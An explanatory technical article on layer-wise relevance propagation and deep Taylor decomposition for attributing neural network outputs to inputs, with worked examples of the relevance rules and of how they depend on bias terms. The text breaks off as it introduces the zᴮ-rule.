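# Explaining neural network outputs by relevance propagation, and what the methods assume about bias terms

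## What does it mean to divide a network's output among its inputs?

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 5 for the class "boat". A relevance method splits the 5 into parts, one for each pixel. It finds the parts by working backward from the output, one layer at a time.

The best-known method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They defined it by constraints that the scores have to satisfy, so several rules for computing the scores count as LRP. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; journal version 2017), Montavon, Bach and colleagues, a group with many of the same members,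 considered the choice of rules mainly heuristic and looked for a theory behind them. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, derives rules of this kind from Taylor expansions, which approximate a function by its value and slope at a reference point.

That derivation assumes that every neuron's bias term, a constant the neuron adds to its inputs, is zero or negative. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, so an off-the-shelf network will usually violate the assumption. People still apply the methods to such networks, for photographs and other kinds of data. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses LRP as its primary method for tracing the outputs of models of gene activity back to genes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests three LRP rules on a network that forecasts a chaotic system.

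### Neurons, layers and scores

A neural network consists of simple computing units, the neurons, in successive layers. Neuron $j$ takes the values $x_i$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and adds its bias term $b_j$. It then applies an activation function $g$ to the result:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j).$$

The sum $z_j$ is the pre-activation. The value $x_j$ is the neuron's output, or activation, and is an input to the next layer. Training sets the weights and the bias terms. A bias term is a constant, like the intercept of a straight line, and is unrelated to bias in the sense of prejudice or skewed data.

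A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $g(z) = \max(0, z)$. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its output is above zero, and the bias term shifts the point at which it becomes active. With one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −2, the neuron outputs zero until the input exceeds 2. With a bias of +2, it is already active when the input is zero, and its output there is 2.

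The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class. Each neuron computes a class score, or logit, and softmax usually turns the logits into probabilities. Most explanations start from the logit of one class, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also uses this quantity for classifiers. Below, $f(x)$ is the output to be explained and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input, with $d$ pixels or other features.

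### Attribution, and two properties that do not settle it

An attribution assigns each input feature $x_i$ a number $R_i$, its relevance, which is that feature's share of the output. Relevances are specific to one input, so the same pixel can have a high relevance in one picture and none in the next. For images, one can display the relevances as a heatmap in the shape of the picture, usually with red for positive and blue for negative. Bach and colleagues interpret positive relevance as evidence that the object is present and negative relevance as evidence against it.

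What should such numbers satisfy? For functions $f$ that are never negative, Montavon and colleagues asked for two properties: conservation, which they took over from Bach and colleagues, and positivity. An attribution is conservative if, for every input, the relevances add up to the output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} R_i = f(x).$$

It is positive if no $R_i$ is below zero. They called an attribution with both properties consistent. (Other authors call conservation "completeness", sometimes with a reference value subtracted from the output.)

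Conservation lets a reader treat the relevances as shares of the output. If the output is 5 and a pixel has relevance 1, the pixel accounts for a fifth. Positivity rules out contradictory evidence. A clue for something else can never cancel a clue for the boat, so an output of zero forces every relevance to zero. But real networks can contain contradictory evidence. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set pixels of a handwritten digit to zero one after another, starting with those that had the lowest relevance, and the class score went up. Some pixels had been counting against the class, which a heatmap without negative values could not have shown.

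Even together, the two properties leave almost everything open. Take the uniform heatmap, which gives every pixel

$$R_i = \frac{f(x)}{d}.$$

If a picture has 1,000 pixels and a score of 5, dividing the score equally gives each pixel 0.005, whether it belongs to the boat or to the sky. This heatmap is consistent because the relevances add up to 5 and none is negative, but it is useless. Montavon and colleagues make the same point with the uniform heatmap and another that gives the full score to the first pixel in the corner. Neither heatmap depends on anything inside the network except its final output. Montavon and colleagues concluded that nobody can write down all the properties a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest.

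Bach and colleagues had already given a less extreme example. Suppose a linear classifier adds two terms, 4 from the first input and −1 from the second, for an output of 3. Splitting the 3 in proportion to the terms' absolute sizes gives 2.4 to the first input and 0.6 to the second. These scores sum to 3, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. The original terms, 4 and −1, also sum to 3, and are surely the scores most people would want. Conservation rules out scores that cannot be shares of the output, but a bad division can satisfy it as well as a good one.

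### What would change the output, and what makes it up

An older way to identify which inputs matter is to take derivatives. The derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes when $x_i$ changes a little. The derivatives for all inputs make up the gradient, and methods that score inputs by its entries, or by their absolute or squared values, are called sensitivity analysis or saliency methods.

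Sensitivity and decomposition can rank the same inputs in opposite order. Ancona and colleagues use a model of two investments, whose value after ten years is

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The derivatives of the final capital with respect to the two amounts invested are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. Suppose the investor started with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The final capital is then 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. Both rankings are correct, because the derivatives measure how much an extra dollar would change the final capital, while the shares measure how much of it came from each investment.

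For images, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the contrast as one between asking "what makes this image more/less a car?" and asking "what makes this image a car?". They also point out that the squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient. This measures how steep the function is at $x$ and has no fixed relation to the value $f(x)$. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) makes the same distinction, reserving the word "attribution" for methods whose scores should add up, at least approximately, to the output.

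### Gradient×input and linear regions

The investment example already used the simplest decomposition there is: multiply each input by the derivative with respect to it.

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient×input multiplies each input's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. An input therefore gets a large score only if it is far from zero and the output is sensitive to it. A black pixel with value zero gets a score of zero, however sensitive the output is to it.

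Multiplying by the input changes the scores a great deal in practice. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that physicists use as a standard example of chaos, and compared the scores of several methods at 500 states of the system. The correlation between plain derivatives and gradient×input-type scores, including those from LRP, was between −0.08 and 0.02. When they ignored the signs, it rose to at most 0.35. Part of the reason for the low correlation is that they had shifted each input to an average of zero, so inputs were often negative, and multiplying by a negative input flips the sign of the derivative. The contrast would probably be milder for inputs that are never negative. Still, the result means that one kind of score can't be used as a substitute for the other.

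For a linear function without a constant, gradient×input is exactly conservative. Whether it is conservative for a network depends on the form of the function the network computes. At any input, each ReLU neuron is either active and passes on its pre-activation, or inactive and contributes zero. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single weighted sum plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear formula in each.

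Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six conflicting definitions of a linear region in use. Some define a region by which neurons are active and others by the function alone, and they differ on whether a region must be connected. These differences matter for counting regions, but for explaining outputs it is enough to define a linear region as a connected set of inputs on which the network's gradient is constant.

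Within a linear region, then,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + c,$$

where the derivatives and the constant $c$ stay the same throughout the region. Gradient×input accounts for the first part and leaves out $c$. If the network has no bias terms, $c$ is zero and nothing is missing. The reason is easy to check: doubling the input doubles every pre-activation, so no neuron switches on or off and the output doubles too. The same holds for any positive factor, which leaves no room for a constant.

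If the network has bias terms, $c$ comes from them. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that for a ReLU network, $c$ equals the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. Each bias is therefore weighted by how strongly the output depends on it at the given input, and an inactive neuron's bias contributes nothing.

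A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows what this does:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1).$$

Between 0 and 1 only the first neuron is active, so the function is $x$ and $c = 0$. Above 1 both are active, so the function is $2x - 1$ and $c = -1$. At $x = 3$, for example, the output is 5 but gradient×input gives 6. Because the constant differs between regions, subtracting a single fixed value cannot correct for it at every input. Srinivas and Fleuret make this point when they write that leaving out the constant of a linear model looks harmless, but that in a network every neuron has one and the effects compound.

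### The constant that belongs to no input

The difficulty does not need a network. Take

$$f(x) = 2x + 3$$

at $x = 1$. The output is 5. The input accounts for 2 of it, since the weight is 2 and the input is 1. The remaining 3 would be there whatever the input was, and belongs to no input.

Gradient×input gives $x$ a relevance of 2, which describes its role fairly but breaks conservation. Giving $x$ the whole 5 restores conservation, but credits $x$ with the constant 3, which doesn't depend on it. The problem is easier to see with several inputs. For linear classifiers, Bach and colleagues suggested dividing the constant equally among the inputs. For $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, this gives 3.5 to the first input and 1.5 to the second. The second input gets 30% of the relevance even though it is zero and the output would still be 5 without the $x_2$ term.

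Another option is to explain only part of the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever the network detects. With zero as the baseline, only the difference $f(1) - f(0) = 5 - 3 = 2$ needs explaining, and a relevance of 2 accounts for all of it. This works as long as the baseline makes sense. A black image may adequately represent "nothing there". But as Higgs and colleagues observe, the Lorenz system never visits the state where all three values are zero, and after the usual rescaling of the data, zero means the average state instead. The relevance also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of $x = -1.5$, where $2x + 3$ is zero, the relevance of the input is $2 \cdot (1 + 1.5) = 5$, which equals the full output, so conservation holds. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive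 method of this kind has a reference point, whether or not its users state it.

One can also keep the constant as a separate item. Srinivas and Fleuret do this for networks, scoring the bias terms as well as the inputs. They argue that something like this is unavoidable because a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, the weights and the constant, and a list of $D$ scores cannot summarize them all. If the 3 in the example were 300, the gradient and the gradient×input score would both still be 2, but the output would be 302. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, likewise complain that attribution methods usually overlook the bias. But with the constant kept separate, the explanation no longer divides the output among the inputs, which was the original aim.

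In a network this choice comes up at every neuron, and the sign of the bias matters. The neuron $\max(0, 2x + 3)$ outputs 3 when its input is zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. The neuron $\max(0, 2x - 3)$ outputs 0 when its input is zero, but at $x = 4$ the weighted input is 8 and the output is only 5. A method that conserves the total must then assign the input less than the 8 it contributed.

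## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute its scores?

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output among the input pixels one layer at a time, by dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons directly below it. This is easier than dividing the output among thousands of pixels at once. All bias terms are zero in this section, so a neuron's pre-activation is the sum of its weighted inputs, $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$. The product $x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$.

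### The backward pass

The network first processes the input as usual, and the software stores every activation. The backward pass then goes as follows:

1. Choose the output neuron to explain and set its relevance equal to its score. Set the relevance of all other output neurons to zero.
2. Split the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among its inputs. Bach and colleagues call the part that goes to input $i$ a message, written $R_{i \leftarrow j}$.
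3. Add up the messages that each lower neuron receives: $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one layer further down, until the messages reach the input.

Montavon's *Tutorial: Implementing Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) runs this procedure on a photograph of a castle, using VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The network's score is 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". To explain the castle score, the tutorial sets the starting relevance to 11.0 at the castle neuron and zero at the other 999. Starting with 9.5 at the church neuron instead would explain the church score and give the pixels different relevances.

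The messages from a neuron have to add up to its relevance:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j.$$

This condition ensures conservation. The messages between two neighboring layers add up to the total relevance of the upper layer and also to that of the lower layer, so the two totals are equal. This holds for every pair of neighboring layers, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the output score. Step 2 can use any rule whose shares at each neuron add up to one, and the variants of LRP differ only in how they choose those shares.

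### LRP-0, worked by hand

The simplest rule, LRP-0, makes each share proportional to the contribution:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, A and B, whose outputs are added:

$$A = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad B = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = A + B.$$

For the input $(2, 1)$, neuron A outputs 1, neuron B outputs 3, and the network's output is 4.

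The backward pass starts with a relevance of 4 at the output. Neurons A and B contributed 1 and 3 to it, so these are also their relevances. The inputs contributed 2 and −1 to neuron A, which has a pre-activation of 1 and a relevance of 1, so the messages from A are 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. The contributions to neuron B were 2 and 1, and its messages are 2 and 1 as well. Adding up the messages gives

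$$R_1 = 2 + 2 = 4, \qquad R_2 = -1 + 1 = 0.$$

$x_2$ gets no relevance even though both neurons use it. It lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1, so the two effects cancel. As long as both neurons are active, the output is $(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1$.

### Negative contributions

Under LRP-0, a negative contribution to a neuron with positive relevance produces a negative message, so the positive messages must add up to more than the neuron's relevance. Neuron A, for example, had a relevance of 1 but sent a message of 2 to $x_1$. With contributions of 100 and −99, a neuron with a relevance of 1 would send messages of 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues pointed out that, for a given relevance, the messages grow without bound as $z_j$ approaches zero, and they proposed two remedies.

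One is the ε-rule, which adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

Negative contributions still produce negative messages, but all messages from a neuron shrink by the same factor, so some relevance is lost. The loss is greatest at neurons with a small pre-activation. With ε = 1 in the lower layer of the example, neuron A passes on half of its relevance and neuron B passes on three quarters. The inputs receive 2.5 and 0.25, so 1.25 of the original 4 is lost. An ε of 1 is large for such small numbers. Montavon's tutorial sets ε to 0.1 or 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations.

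The other remedy is the αβ-rule, which divides relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately. In the form that Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give it,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

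Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, and $(\cdot)^-$ does the opposite. The positive contributions together get α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones get −β times. (Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) A popular choice is α = 2 and β = 1, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues recommend because it gives sharp heatmaps and shows contradicting evidence. However, the amount of contradicting evidence it shows depends partly on the setting, because a neuron with only one negative contribution, however tiny, sends that input a message of −1 times its whole relevance.

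The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only if a neuron has both positive and negative contributions. Neuron B in the example has no negative contributions to subtract, so with α = 2 it would pass on twice its relevance unless the software makes an exception. This rarely matters in a large network, where nearly every neuron has both kinds.

With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions get no relevance at all. If the inputs $x_i$ are never negative, as is the case for the outputs of ReLU neurons, a contribution has the same sign as its weight, and the αβ-rule becomes the z⁺-rule:

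$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j.$$

Without biases, an active ReLU neuron has at least one positive contribution, so the z⁺-rule's denominator cannot be zero where there is relevance to pass on. If the output score is positive, every relevance below it is zero or positive. The rule therefore satisfies both conservation and positivity. Samek, Montavon and colleagues note that Excitation Backprop uses the same rule.

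The γ-rule is a compromise between LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} R_j, \qquad \gamma \geq 0.$$

With γ = 0, this is LRP-0. As γ grows, negative contributions count for less and the rule approaches the z⁺-rule, as Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

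To compare the rules, take a neuron with three non-negative inputs that contribute 4, 1 and −2. Its pre-activation is 3. Suppose its relevance is also 3.

| Rule | Message for 4 | Message for 1 | Message for −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 | −3 | 3 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 3 |
| z⁺-rule | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |

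The ratio between the two positive messages is 4 to 1 in every row, but the rules differ in how much weight they give the negative contribution.

### Two conservative answers for the same network

Now apply the z⁺-rule to the two-neuron network. The output neuron has only positive contributions, so A and B again get relevances of 1 and 3. The only positive contribution to neuron A is from $x_1$, which gets all of A's relevance. Neuron B has no negative contributions, and its messages are 2 and 1 as before. The result is

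$$R_1 = 1 + 2 = 3, \qquad R_2 = 0 + 1 = 1.$$

LRP-0 gave $(4, 0)$ and the z⁺-rule gives $(3, 1)$. Both add up to 4, because under both rules the shares at every neuron add up to one. At neuron A these shares are 2 and −1 under LRP-0, and 1 and 0 under the z⁺-rule. This moves one unit of relevance from $x_1$ to $x_2$ without changing the total. The γ-rule can produce anything in between. Working through the same steps with a general γ gives

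$$R_2 = \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}, \qquad R_1 = 4 - R_2,$$

so $x_2$ gets 0 for γ = 0, a third for γ = 0.25, and close to 1 for very large γ.

Which answer is better depends on what one wants to know. Setting $x_2$ to zero would leave the output at 4, which agrees with the zero relevance from LRP-0. The z⁺-rule's relevance of 1 would mislead anyone who reads it as the amount the output would lose without $x_2$. But LRP-0 also gives zero to an input that the network doesn't use, whereas $x_2$ supplies a third of neuron B's pre-activation. The z⁺-rule shows that support but leaves out the equal and opposite effect on neuron A.

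### Why LRP-0 equals gradient×input in a ReLU network

Gradient×input gives the same answer, $(4, 0)$, with a much simpler calculation. While both neurons are active, the output is $2x_1$, so its gradient is $(2, 0)$. Multiplying this elementwise by the input $(2, 1)$ gives $(4, 0)$. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 always gives the same relevances as gradient×input.

The proof goes down the network one layer at a time, and shows that every neuron, not just every input, satisfies

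$$R_j = x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

At the output this is true because the relevance is the score itself, and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it is true for all neurons $j$ in some layer. An active ReLU neuron has $x_j = z_j$, so dividing its relevance by its pre-activation leaves the derivative:

$$\frac{R_j}{z_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

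An inactive neuron has $x_j = 0$ and therefore no relevance to pass on. Adding up the LRP-0 messages for a neuron $i$ in the layer below gives

$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} x_i w_{ij} \frac{R_j}{z_j} = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The last step is the chain rule. A small change in $x_i$ changes each active neuron above it by $w_{ij}$ times as much and leaves the inactive ones at zero. (Exactly at $z_j = 0$ the ReLU has no derivative, and the usual convention is to set it to zero.)

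Ancona and colleagues prove this equality for the ε-rule and credit the result to two groups who found it in 2016. Under that rule, the equality is exact only in the limit as ε approaches zero. With ε = 1 in the lower layer, the example gave $(2.5, 0.25)$ instead of $(4, 0)$.

The derivation also weakens Bach and colleagues' concern about small denominators. They considered $z_j$ approaching zero while $R_j$ stays fixed. If every layer of a ReLU network uses LRP-0, $R_j$ shrinks along with $z_j$ and their ratio remains an ordinary derivative. Ancona and colleagues make a similar observation about activation functions that pass through zero. Large messages of opposite sign can still arise, but only to the extent that the gradient and the contributions are large.

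Applying LRP-0 to every layer of a ReLU network gives the same scores as gradient×input. The other LRP rules can give different scores because they treat positive and negative contributions differently or discard some of the relevance.

### Computing relevance with ordinary gradient software

Training a network already requires a backward pass, which computes derivatives layer by layer, and every deep learning library has fast code for it. LRP can reuse this code. Montavon's tutorial writes the rules in a common form by letting a function ρ change the weights. For LRP-0 and the ε-rule, $\rho(w) = w$. For the γ-rule, $\rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$. The z⁺-rule fits the same form with $\rho(w) = w^+$. Each layer then takes four short computations:

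$$z_j = \varepsilon + \sum_i x_i\, \rho(w_{ij}), \qquad s_j = \frac{R_j}{z_j}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \rho(w_{ij})\, s_j, \qquad R_i = x_i c_i.$$

The first step is a forward pass through a single layer with changed weights. The second and fourth steps are a division and a multiplication for each neuron. The third step is the same operation that training uses to send derivatives back through a layer. A library can compute it as the gradient of $\sum_j z_j s_j$ with respect to the layer's inputs, with every $s_j$ held constant. LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule keep ε only as a tiny number, $10^{-9}$ in the tutorial, to prevent division by zero.

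For the z⁺-rule in the example's lower layer, the changed weights are $(1, 0)$ for neuron A and $(1, 1)$ for neuron B. This gives $z_A = 2$ and $z_B = 3$. Dividing the relevances 1 and 3 by these values gives $s_A = 0.5$ and $s_B = 1$. Then $c_1 = 1.5$ and $c_2 = 1$, and multiplying by the inputs 2 and 1 gives $(3, 1)$ again. The αβ-rule needs the four computations twice, once with the positive weights and once with the negative ones.

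For the ε-rule, Ancona and colleagues found an even shorter way. They let the library run its usual backward pass through the whole network, but replace each activation function's derivative with the function's output divided by its input. Multiplying the result by the network's input gives the relevances. Their code for the replacement is five lines long. At an active ReLU neuron, output divided by input is 1, which is also the ReLU's derivative, so in a ReLU network the replacement changes almost nothing and the relevances again equal gradient×input.

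LRP takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. The four-step version takes a little more, since it runs each layer again with changed weights, but the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Methods that cover up parts of an image and measure how the score changes need a new forward pass for every part, and Ancona and colleagues mention running times of up to hours for a single image. According to Samek, Arras and colleagues, LRP can produce hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

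### Why practitioners mix the rules

Conservation only requires the shares at each neuron to add up to one, so a user can apply different rules in different layers. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview*, advise choosing the rule by depth, and many later users have followed some version of their scheme. Montavon's tutorial applies it to VGG-16. This network has thirteen convolutional layers, in which each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each neuron connects to everything in the layer below. The tutorial uses LRP-0 for the fully connected layers, the ε-rule for the upper six convolutional layers, the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 for the next six, and a special rule for the layer that reads the pixels.

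Samek, Arras and colleagues explain that LRP-0 stays close to the function and its gradient, which is an advantage near the output, where only a few simple operations remain to be explained. Over many layers, this becomes a disadvantage because the gradient of a deep network can differ greatly between two nearly identical inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients. Since LRP-0 amounts to gradient×input, its heatmaps become just as noisy.

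Further down the network, the ε-rule removes some of this noise. Neurons whose incoming contributions are weak or nearly cancel have a small pre-activation, so they lose most of their relevance to ε. The remaining relevance is concentrated on fewer neurons.

The lower convolutional layers pose a different problem, because so many nonlinear layers lie between a pixel and the output that it is hard to say whether an individual pixel counted for or against the class. Samek, Arras and colleagues think it more practical to assign relevance to groups of neighboring pixels, and favoring positive contributions has this effect. In the example, the z⁺-rule gave $(3, 1)$ where LRP-0 gave $(4, 0)$. If the two inputs were neighboring pixels, the z⁺-rule would have marked both, while LRP-0 would have marked only one. The z⁺-rule's heatmap is smoother, but it may sometimes lose real differences between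 pixels.

Pixels need a separate rule because the γ- and z⁺-rules assume inputs that are never negative. Standard preprocessing shifts many pixel values below zero, and a negative pixel with a negative weight makes a positive contribution that the z⁺-rule would miss. The zᴮ-rule, from deep Taylor decomposition, measures a pixel's distance from the lowest value it can take if the weight is positive, and from the highest if the weight is negative, so that no share is below zero.

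The scheme varies between papers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses LRP to search for flaws in image classifiers, applies the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and the zᴮ-rule near the input, and does not use LRP-0. The treatment of max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, also varies. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest giving all the relevance to the neuron with the largest value, but Montavon's tutorial divides it as though the layer had computed an average.

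The arguments for mixing rules rest largely on experience with image classifiers. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek, Arras and colleagues propose starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, which leaves no parameters to set. They find that this spreads relevance over somewhat too much of the picture in ordinary image classification. But they use it themselves for the image-processing part of a network that answers questions about pictures, where it had done better than a mixture of rules in earlier experiments. If a task has an objective measure of explanation quality, they suggest trying different combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores best.

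## Why does deep Taylor decomposition ask for biases that are not positive?

Conservation does not determine how a neuron should split its relevance, and the variants of LRP choose the split largely from experience. Deep Taylor decomposition instead derives it from the function the neuron computes, which requires a reference point where the neuron's output is zero. A zero or negative bias guarantees that such a point exists in the region the method searches.

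### Expanding a function at a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point $\tilde{x}$ has this form:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + r.$$

The residual $r$ is whatever the straight-line approximation misses. If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the reference point is a root point. The first term then disappears, and each term of the sum belongs to a single input. Montavon and colleagues use these terms as relevances:

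$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

For the function $2x + 3$, the baseline of −1.5 that accounted for the full output is such a root.

A good root removes the detected object from the input $x$ and changes as little else as possible, so Montavon and colleagues look for the root nearest to $x$. Their example is a network that detects buildings. If $x$ is a photograph of a building, the root could be the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting the root from $x$ leaves only the building, and the derivatives measure how strongly each pixel affects the network's output.

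The residual is not assigned to any input, so conservation fails unless the residual is zero. The residual can even equal the whole output. The function $f(x) = x^2$ has its only root at 0, where its slope is also 0. At $x = 3$ the output is 9, but the relevance is $0 \cdot 3 = 0$ and the residual is 9. Other smooth non-negative functions have the same problem, because they are at their minimum wherever they are zero, and their slope there is zero. A useful root of a non-negative function therefore has to lie at a kink, where the slope depends on the side from which one approaches, and ReLU networks have many kinks.

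### Why expand one neuron at a time?

Expanding the whole network at once requires finding its nearest root, which takes an iterative search that repeatedly evaluates the network and its gradient. The search may fail because the problem is generally not convex. In the journal version of their paper, Montavon and colleagues add that the result is often useless even when the search succeeds. Earlier work on large networks had found that the nearest root can be visually indistinguishable from the original image, in which case the difference between the two images contains nothing that a person could recognize as the object.

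In a ReLU network without biases, a root can be found without a search. In their later survey of interpretation methods, Montavon and colleagues shrink the input toward zero, which keeps it in the same linear region while the output also goes to zero. The resulting Taylor expansion has no residual, and its terms are exactly gradient×input. The derivation is sound, but gradient×input produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks.

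Deep Taylor decomposition breaks the problem up. It treats the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron as a function of the activations $x_i$ in the layer below, and expands this small function at a root of its own, $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$. Each lower neuron adds up the terms that it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}^{(j)}} \left(x_i - \tilde{x}_i^{(j)}\right).$$

The small functions are much easier to handle. A ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active, so a Taylor expansion at the edge of its active region has no residual. Finding that edge means solving one linear equation.

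### The general formula for one hidden layer

Montavon and colleagues begin with a network that adds up the outputs of one layer of ReLU neurons:

$$x_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad f(x) = \sum_j x_j, \qquad b_j \leq 0.$$

The two-neuron example has this form, with $A = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $B = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, and both biases equal to zero.

The backward pass starts at the output, whose relevance is the sum of the ReLU outputs $x_j$. These cannot be negative, so their sum is zero only when every $x_j$ is zero, and that point is the root for the Taylor expansion. The derivative with respect to each $x_j$ is 1, so each neuron's relevance is its own output, $R_j = x_j$. This step does not involve the biases.

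Next, each neuron has to pass $R_j$ on to the inputs. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. For an active one, choose a direction $v$ and move the input along the line $x - t v$, starting at $t = 0$. The pre-activation starts at $R_j$ and falls by $\sum_i v_i w_{ij}$ for each unit of $t$, so it reaches zero at

$$t = \frac{R_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}.$$

By then, input $i$ has changed by $t v_i$. Multiplying this change by the derivative $w_{ij}$ gives the message:

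$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j.$$

Each rule below follows from this formula with a particular choice of $v$. The bias affects the size of $R_j$ and the distance $t$ to the root, but it does not appear in the shares. The messages add up to $R_j$ for any bias, as long as the denominator is not zero.

### Three directions, three rules

If the inputs can take any value, one can use the nearest root of all. The shortest way to it runs along the neuron's weights, so $v_i = w_{ij}$. This gives the w²-rule:

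$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2} R_j.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$, neuron A outputs 1 and has weights of 1 and −1. Its nearest root is $(1.5, 1.5)$, and each input gets 0.5. The shares depend only on the weights, so an input whose value is zero can get as much relevance as any other. The heatmap still differs from picture to picture because $R_j$ does.

Inputs from a ReLU layer are never negative, and the nearest root may lie outside this permitted range. Searching the whole range is harder, so Montavon and colleagues search only the line segment from $x$ to the point where all inputs with positive weights are zero and the others are unchanged. Samek and colleagues describe this search as progressively deactivating the positively contributing inputs until almost no relevance is left. The search direction is $v_i = x_i$ for inputs with positive weights and $v_i = 0$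 for the rest. Substituting this direction into the general formula makes the shares proportional to $x_i w_{ij}^+$, which is the z⁺-rule.

For neuron A, the search lowers $x_1$ from 2 to 1 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. The root is $(1, 1)$, and $x_1$ gets all of A's relevance.

Pixels have a lowest value $l_i \leq 0$ and a highest value $h_i \geq 0$. For them, the search moves every input with a positive weight toward $l_i$ and every input with a negative weight toward $h_i$, so that each change lowers the pre-activation. This gives the zᴮ-rule:

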